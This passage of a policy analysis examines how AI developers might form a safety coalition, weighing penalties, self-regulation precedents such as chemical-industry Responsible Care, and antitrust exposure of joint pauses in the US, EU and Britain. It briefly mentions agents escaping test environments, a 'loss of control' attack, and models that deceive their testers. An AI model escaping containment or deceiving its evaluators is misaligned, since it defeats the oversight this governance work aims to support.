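These figures leave out the cost of running the institution and assume that outsiders contribute nothing. Without an institution, a person who contributes nothing keeps 20, so in the first version three members do better with an institution even if the fourth person free rides. In the second version, two members are enough. Barrett's model implies that these small groups should be stable. But most of the institutions that subjects set up included all four people. Subjects often refused to form a smaller one, even though refusing left them worse off. Their refusal acted like an unwritten minimum participation clause, and it left some groups with no institution.

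Who holds the power to punish also matters. *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) reports on a study of 1,543 farmers from 50 Ugandan cooperatives. One person in a group, the monitor, could fine the others for giving too little. Some groups elected their monitor, and others got one by lottery. Both kinds had the same powers, but farmers gave more under an elected monitor. Members of an AI coalition might therefore comply better with a hub whose head they helped to choose, though they would have to resist electing someone lenient.

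Experiments with students and farmers playing for small sums can show which rules people tend to accept and what they do when others free ride. Chief executives' resentment of a rival that cheats may likewise make them readier to punish than profit alone would suggest. But the experiments can't show how large a penalty would deter a company, because its board answers to shareholders and may have billions at stake and months to plan. The subjects could also see exactly what everyone had contributed, something AI companies can't do with their rivals. Elections for a monitor may work differently when the voters are five competing companies with legal advice.

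### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry has tested self-regulation at full scale. Public trust in the industry collapsed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the late 1980s the industry's main trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. For many years no outsider checked whether members followed the codes.

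King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' factories with those of other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because careless companies can join for the reputation and change little.

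Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead if the companies that join already differ from those that stay out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on how well the statistical correction works, but the earlier study also found that membership did not help.

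The same two economists found a very different effect on accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69 per cent, over the same years and with equally little outside checking. One plausible reason is that shared codes can help a company do what is already in its interest. An explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

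An AI coalition without penalties might follow the same pattern. Developers could learn from one another how to stop agents from escaping their test environments, since an escape embarrasses the company and can bring lawsuits. They would have much less reason to keep a promise that slows them down and that nobody can see them break, such as a promise to hold a model back from internal research.

The trade association began requiring outside certification in 2005. The pollution estimates above end in 2001, so they don't show its effect. Certifiers mainly check whether a company has a suitable management system and follows it, so a company can pass and still pollute more than its neighbour. Far fewer studies cover the later years, so an AI coalition should not assume that certification alone solves the problem. Audits under the White House Accord could have the same weakness, since they too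 assess controls rather than results.

### Penalties and who can impose them

AI developers have a wider choice of penalties than the chemical industry used. Which ones are available depends on the shape of the coalition:

| Penalty | Pair (A and B) | Hub | Common body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The wronged partner, if the agreement allows it | The hub, if its contracts let it name members | The body, automatically or after a vote |
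| Loss of shared information | The wronged partner alone | The hub, for whatever passes through it | All the other members together |
| Expulsion | The partner, by ending the agreement | The hub's board, or the leading developer if it is the hub | The other members, by vote |
| Contract damages | The partner, through a court or arbitrator | The hub, or other members if the contracts give them that right | Any member, if the text is a binding contract |
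| Withheld computing power | The partner, if it supplies any | A leading developer that supplies it, or a government with legal powers over chips; a neutral hub needs suppliers' help | Members that supply it |
| Action over broken public promises | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC, perhaps with evidence from the hub | The FTC, perhaps with evidence from the body |

Publicity is quick and needs few resources. It works best on a company whose customers, such as banks and hospitals, choose it because they trust it, and least on one whose customers mainly want the most capable model. An evaluator's statement that a developer refused access can be effective even without proof of a breach, because customers will suspect one.

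Losing access to shared information is a fair penalty for a member that failed to share, as long as urgent warnings still reach it. Expulsion is riskier, because the other members lose their evaluator inside the expelled company. A temporary suspension that leaves the evaluator in place would usually be better. Members that jointly refuse to deal with a competitor also risk being accused of an illegal boycott under competition law.

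Contract damages work best when members fix the sum in advance, because B would struggle to prove in court how much it lost when A skipped a test. Each member could also leave a deposit with the hub. In the earlier example with two partners, a lenient evaluator finds only 30 per cent of breaches, so A's expected loss is 0.3 × 24 = 7.2, less than its gain of 12. If A would also forfeit a deposit of 16 units, its expected loss would rise to 0.3 × 40 = 12, just enough to deter it. American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum far out of proportion to the likely harm, so members should record how they arrived at it.

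Cutting off a developer's computing power is the strongest penalty, because a developer can survive a year of bad press but can't train a frontier model without chips. Some likely members, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, sell computing power to other developers. They would lose revenue by cutting off a customer, but a supplier that competes with the customer also has a reason to exaggerate the breach. An independent body should therefore decide whether there was a breach before any supplier acts.

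The FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception. The Cato Institute asks, however, whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government would stop at fines or effectively ban a product. Until companies know the answers, they can't weigh the penalty against the gain from a breach. The FTC would find a promise with a date easier to enforce than one about "robust" controls.

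A government can also act without waiting for a coalition. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such lawsuits can lead to far larger penalties than a coalition can impose, but they come after the harm and may take years to resolve.

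A developer can escape most of these penalties by changing its promise before it breaks it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained about its abandoned pledge to pause and about a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of its models. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a rival can't rely on a promise that its maker may rewrite. A coalition can prevent this if its agreement requires the other members' consent to a weaker promise, or at least several months' notice during which the old promise still binds. The notice should be long enough for the other members to change their own plans before the developer gains anything.

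## Keeping the arrangement within competition law

Joint pauses and joint penalties both require rivals to act together, and competition law (antitrust, in American usage) exists to stop rivals from doing so at their customers' expense. Whether a court would accept a coalition's agreement depends much more on what the developers agree to do than on why, so the founders can remove a lot of legal risk by choosing their promises carefully.

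### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. A company that acts alone can't violate Section 1. Developers A and B can both stop training new models for a year, as long as each decides independently.

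Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals fixed prices, divided up customers, rigged bids or simply agreed to restrict output, the rivals lose, even if they had good reasons or did little harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
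2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Plaintiffs seldom get past the first step, so the choice between the two methods often decides the case.

Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If developers A and B agree to release their next models six months late, they may sell as many subscriptions as before, but for those six months their customers will have worse models than they would have had under competition. The developers are most likely to have the agreement judged under the rule of reason if they can show that the delay is a necessary part of a wider joint project. If B is testing A's new model, for instance, A could reasonably agree not to release it until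 B has finished. A promise by both companies merely to train more slowly isn't part of any such project.

Customers who sue successfully recover three times their loss plus legal fees. Each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others pay a share. In the earlier illustration of hub fees, A had annual revenue of 500 units and E had 30. If an unlawful delay costs customers 30 units, the court awards 90, and the customers could try to collect all of it from E, equal to three years of its revenue. A small developer therefore has good reason to read the terms of a joint pause closely, even if its models are too weak for the pause to affect them.

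### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. The society forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, leaving the public with dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and any exception had to come from Congress.

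This is awkward for AI developers because the main argument for a coalition has the same form, namely that competition pushes each developer to cut its testing. That argument may be an excellent reason to pass a new law, but it is a poor defence under existing law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's poll of antitrust experts, one unnamed respondent said the 1978 case arguably prevents agencies from weighing lost competition against safety. The respondent also worried that accepting safety as a justification would allow many other social goals to be used in the same way.

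Developers can still argue that an agreement makes competition work better. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a brief analysis was not enough to condemn limits on dentists' advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims. Buyers of AI models have a similar problem. If A to E adopt a common test and publish the results, customers can compare their models, and the developers have a new reason to compete on safety.

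Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme is partly defensible on these grounds. If developer A's model fails a test, A's own pause could count as part of a common testing programme. Developer B's duty to stop related work is much harder to defend, because B's model hasn't failed anything and the duty is partly meant to keep A from falling behind competitors when it reports a failure. A legally safer rule would require B to run the same test on its own model and then decide for itself whether to pause.

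### How separate contracts can become one conspiracy

Developers that sign with a hub instead of with each other still face competition law risk, because a court can treat their separate contracts as one hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

In 1934 the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter addressed to all eight by name. He demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing their best films for less than 25 cents or in double bills. The distributors largely complied, though nobody could show that they had discussed the letter. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court still found an agreement. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand, and each risked losing business if it complied alone.

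In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us, a leading American toy retailer, pressed toy makers not to sell discount warehouse clubs the same toys it sold. The makers didn't want to give up that business while their rivals kept it, so the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000, a court of appeals upheld a finding of conspiracy.

Apple did something similar before it opened its e-book shop in 2010. It signed much the same contract with five large publishers and kept them informed about who else was joining. The contracts let the publishers raise the price of many new bestsellers from $9.99 to $12.99 or $14.99. A court of appeals ruled in 2015 that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy, and Apple paid $450 million under a settlement. A hub can therefore be liable even if it doesn't compete with the companies it connects.

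Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. In 2015 the court of appeals that covers California dismissed a case against guitar makers that had adopted similar advertising rules under pressure from a large retailer. They had attended the same trade meetings, but each also had its own reason to keep an important customer happy. The regular meetings promised in the White House Accord would likewise not be enough by themselves. Courts look for further facts, such as these:

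- Each company knew that its rivals had received the same request.
- Complying made sense for each company only if the others complied too.
- Someone carried assurances between them.
- They all changed course suddenly.

A coalition that follows the game theory deliberately creates this evidence. For example, a minimum participation clause makes the contract proof that the rivals acted together. That is harmless if they agreed to something lawful, such as reporting accidents, but if they agreed to an unlawful pause, a plaintiff can use the contract to prove the agreement directly.

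Even an invitation that nobody accepts carries some risk. The FTC has used a separate law against companies that publicly invited their rivals to raise prices together. A developer that announces "we will slow down if you do" takes a similar risk, though for a more sympathetic reason.

A neutral hub can reduce the competition-law risk by controlling what it passes on. It can tell developer B that B's own model failed a test without mentioning developer A's release date. Its staff should never tell B that developer C is willing to wait if B waits, because that is the kind of assurance Toys "R" Us relayed between toy manufacturers.

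### Standards bodies, expulsions and boycotts

A body that writes safety standards can also be liable for what its volunteers do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the dominant maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's committees. He helped arrange an official reply suggesting that a new rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. A coalition should therefore keep a developer's employees away from any ruling on whether a competitor's model is safe.

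Members of a standards body can break competition law even when they follow its voting rules. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments turned the code into law. The Court said private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

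The legal risk increases when members act together against a company that fails the group's assessment. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a burner maker alleged that an association had denied it a seal of approval after biased tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court said that this would be an illegal boycott if the maker could prove it. An AI coalition would be in a similar position if its members that sell computing power all refused to serve a developer without the coalition's certificate.

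Expelling a member is less risky than such a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buyers' cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing, and the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason. The Court would have applied a stricter test if the cooperative had controlled something that its competitors needed. Expulsion therefore becomes riskier as a coalition becomes more important, for example if large customers start to insist on its certificate. The coalition can protect itself by giving the accused developer written reasons and an appeal to someone who doesn't compete with it. It should also let each supplier decide for itself whether to keep serving that developer.

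### The class action against four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

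The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the same-day replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. The agreement, they say, was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their evidence of confirmation includes a statement three days later by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

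The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They say the slowdown makes these subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and they don't claim that the safety fears are false.

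The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. None of the replies on 12 September set a speed, a date or a limit on computing power, and Altman's main pledge was to admit outside evaluators. Each company could also have independently decided to be more careful after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's delay in November may help the plaintiffs show that development slowed, but not that Anthropic had promised its rivals to slow it. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next training run will produce.

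By 27 October SpaceXAI was trying to leave the case and take its part to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November Mathur-Ashton reported that a judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the other defendants (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling doesn't settle whether the four companies agreed to anything or whether the plaintiffs may represent other subscribers.

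### Whether developers need a waiver

The plaintiffs also use the companies' remarks about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark to show that the companies knew the antitrust risk and Altman's to show that they went ahead anyway.

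Lehane likewise said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, and cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He and Amodei may both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of coordination. Airlines warn each other about dangers but don't agree to delay new aircraft. Amodei wanted a waiver for some of the coordination in the second of his three steps, which includes limits on how fast companies develop models.

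Antitrust officials mostly agreed with Lehane about safety work and showed little sympathy for an exemption. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests because he thought the companies wanted barriers to entry, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On 17 September he said nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

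Jonathan Kanter, who ran the same division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. None of these officials said rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models.

Most of the experts in the Chamber's November poll also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

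Just Security published an argument that fear of antitrust law is a central factor deterring developers from working together to reduce risks. That fear has not stopped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from exchanging information about attempts to copy their models, but lawyers may have blocked or delayed other projects that outsiders never heard about.

### Five designs ranked by exposure

| Design, from least to most exposed | Main legal danger | How to reduce it |
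|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Partners give up separate research or exchange product plans | Limit the project to safety and leave each partner free to do its own research |
| Common test methods | The test favours the models of the companies that wrote it | Publish drafts, hear objections and let each developer decide how to act on its results |
| Threat sharing | Warnings reveal launch plans, or members agree to refuse a customer | Send only technical details, and let each company decide whom to serve |
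| Minimum standards | The rules keep out small rivals or delay everybody's products | Tie each rule to evidence of danger and let outsiders qualify on the same terms |
| Agreed pauses | Rivals directly limit output and innovation | Get a law or government order first, or replace the pause with separate decisions |

The first three designs are close together in the ranking. Threat sharing ranks third because it goes on all year, so employees of rival companies have many opportunities to say too much. It can also lead to a boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the designers said the copying was wrongful. Developers that share the names of companies suspected of copying their models should therefore decide separately whether to ban them.

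Minimum standards vary a lot in how much they delay safe models. Requiring every frontier model to pass a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons would delay a safe model very little, while requiring every model to wait 60 days before release, whatever the test shows, is close to an agreed pause. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

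The developers can get part of the effect of a pause without agreeing to one. Suppose a hub publishes evidence that a training method produces models that deceive their testers. A and B can each stop using the method in response, without telling the other in advance. But neither can then be sure that its rival will stop too, and each may need that assurance before it will slow down.

### What the available protections cover

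| Protection | What it gives a coalition | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and single damages if the partners notify the government | Limits on output and most limits on a partner's other research |
| Joint FTC and Justice Department statement on cybersecurity, 2014 | Assurance that the agencies are unlikely to object to technical threat sharing | Private lawsuits, and any agreement about pace |
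| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | An exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Other dangers, such as biological weapons |
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of one described plan | Private lawsuits, state governments and later changes of mind |
| Proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | A defence for sharing information about several AI dangers | Price-fixing, boycotts and anything in bad faith |
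| A law that orders developers to pause | Little antitrust risk for doing what the law requires | Any further agreement between the developers |

The research act is in force and useful for the least controversial projects. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing owe only actual damages, instead of triple, if they later lose an antitrust case. But the act generally doesn't cover terms that restrict a partner's research outside the project, except where necessary to protect secrets, so it offers little protection for an agreement to pause training. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests and offer appeals, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify if its three founders wrote the rules alone.

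There was little official guidance in 2026. The FTC and the Justice Department had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In March 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said the government wanted to give companies better guidance (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The cybersecurity statement was still in use in September, when Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update it for AI. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November.

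Congress let the 2015 act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. Political objections were still holding up a long-term renewal in June 2026, according to ArcaMax. Founders relying on the act should check that it is in force before sharing anything.

A review letter suits a coalition with a precise plan. The members describe the plan, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to object. A court may take the letter seriously, but the letter wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, as they did in September. Informal approval offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, so friendly talks at the White House won't protect an agreement to pause.

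Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). It covers loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. Schiff's office explains in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) that companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

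Representative Bob Latta, who leads the House version, proposed broader wording. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would also exempt companies that exchange information to coordinate strategies for using delay to reduce security risks. This might cover some agreed pauses, which most other protections leave out. Claims Journal reported in September that the Senate bill had been added to the annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year.

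### Europe and Britain

European Union law is more explicit about slowdowns. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. The carmakers agreed to make cars dirtier than necessary, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to make AI safer, but the case shows that the Commission will punish rivals for holding back technology together even if they haven't fixed prices.

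EU law allows a broader defence than the Sherman Act. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies must judge this themselves, and can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they get it wrong. A separate exemption for joint research runs until June 2035, but rivals generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, which the leading AI developers may well exceed. The Commission's 2023 guidelines describe a safe harbour for some sustainability standards, but it is unclear whether AI safety would count.

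British competition law still closely resembles EU law. Its exemption for joint research has the same general limit of 25 per cent and runs until the end of 2035. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also invites companies to discuss planned environmental agreements with it, and doesn't expect to fine those that have done so openly and followed its advice. It could extend this policy, which currently covers only environmental agreements, to AI developers. A review letter from the US Justice Department would not bind the British or European authorities, so a coalition that sells models in all three markets needs its agreement to comply with competition law in each.
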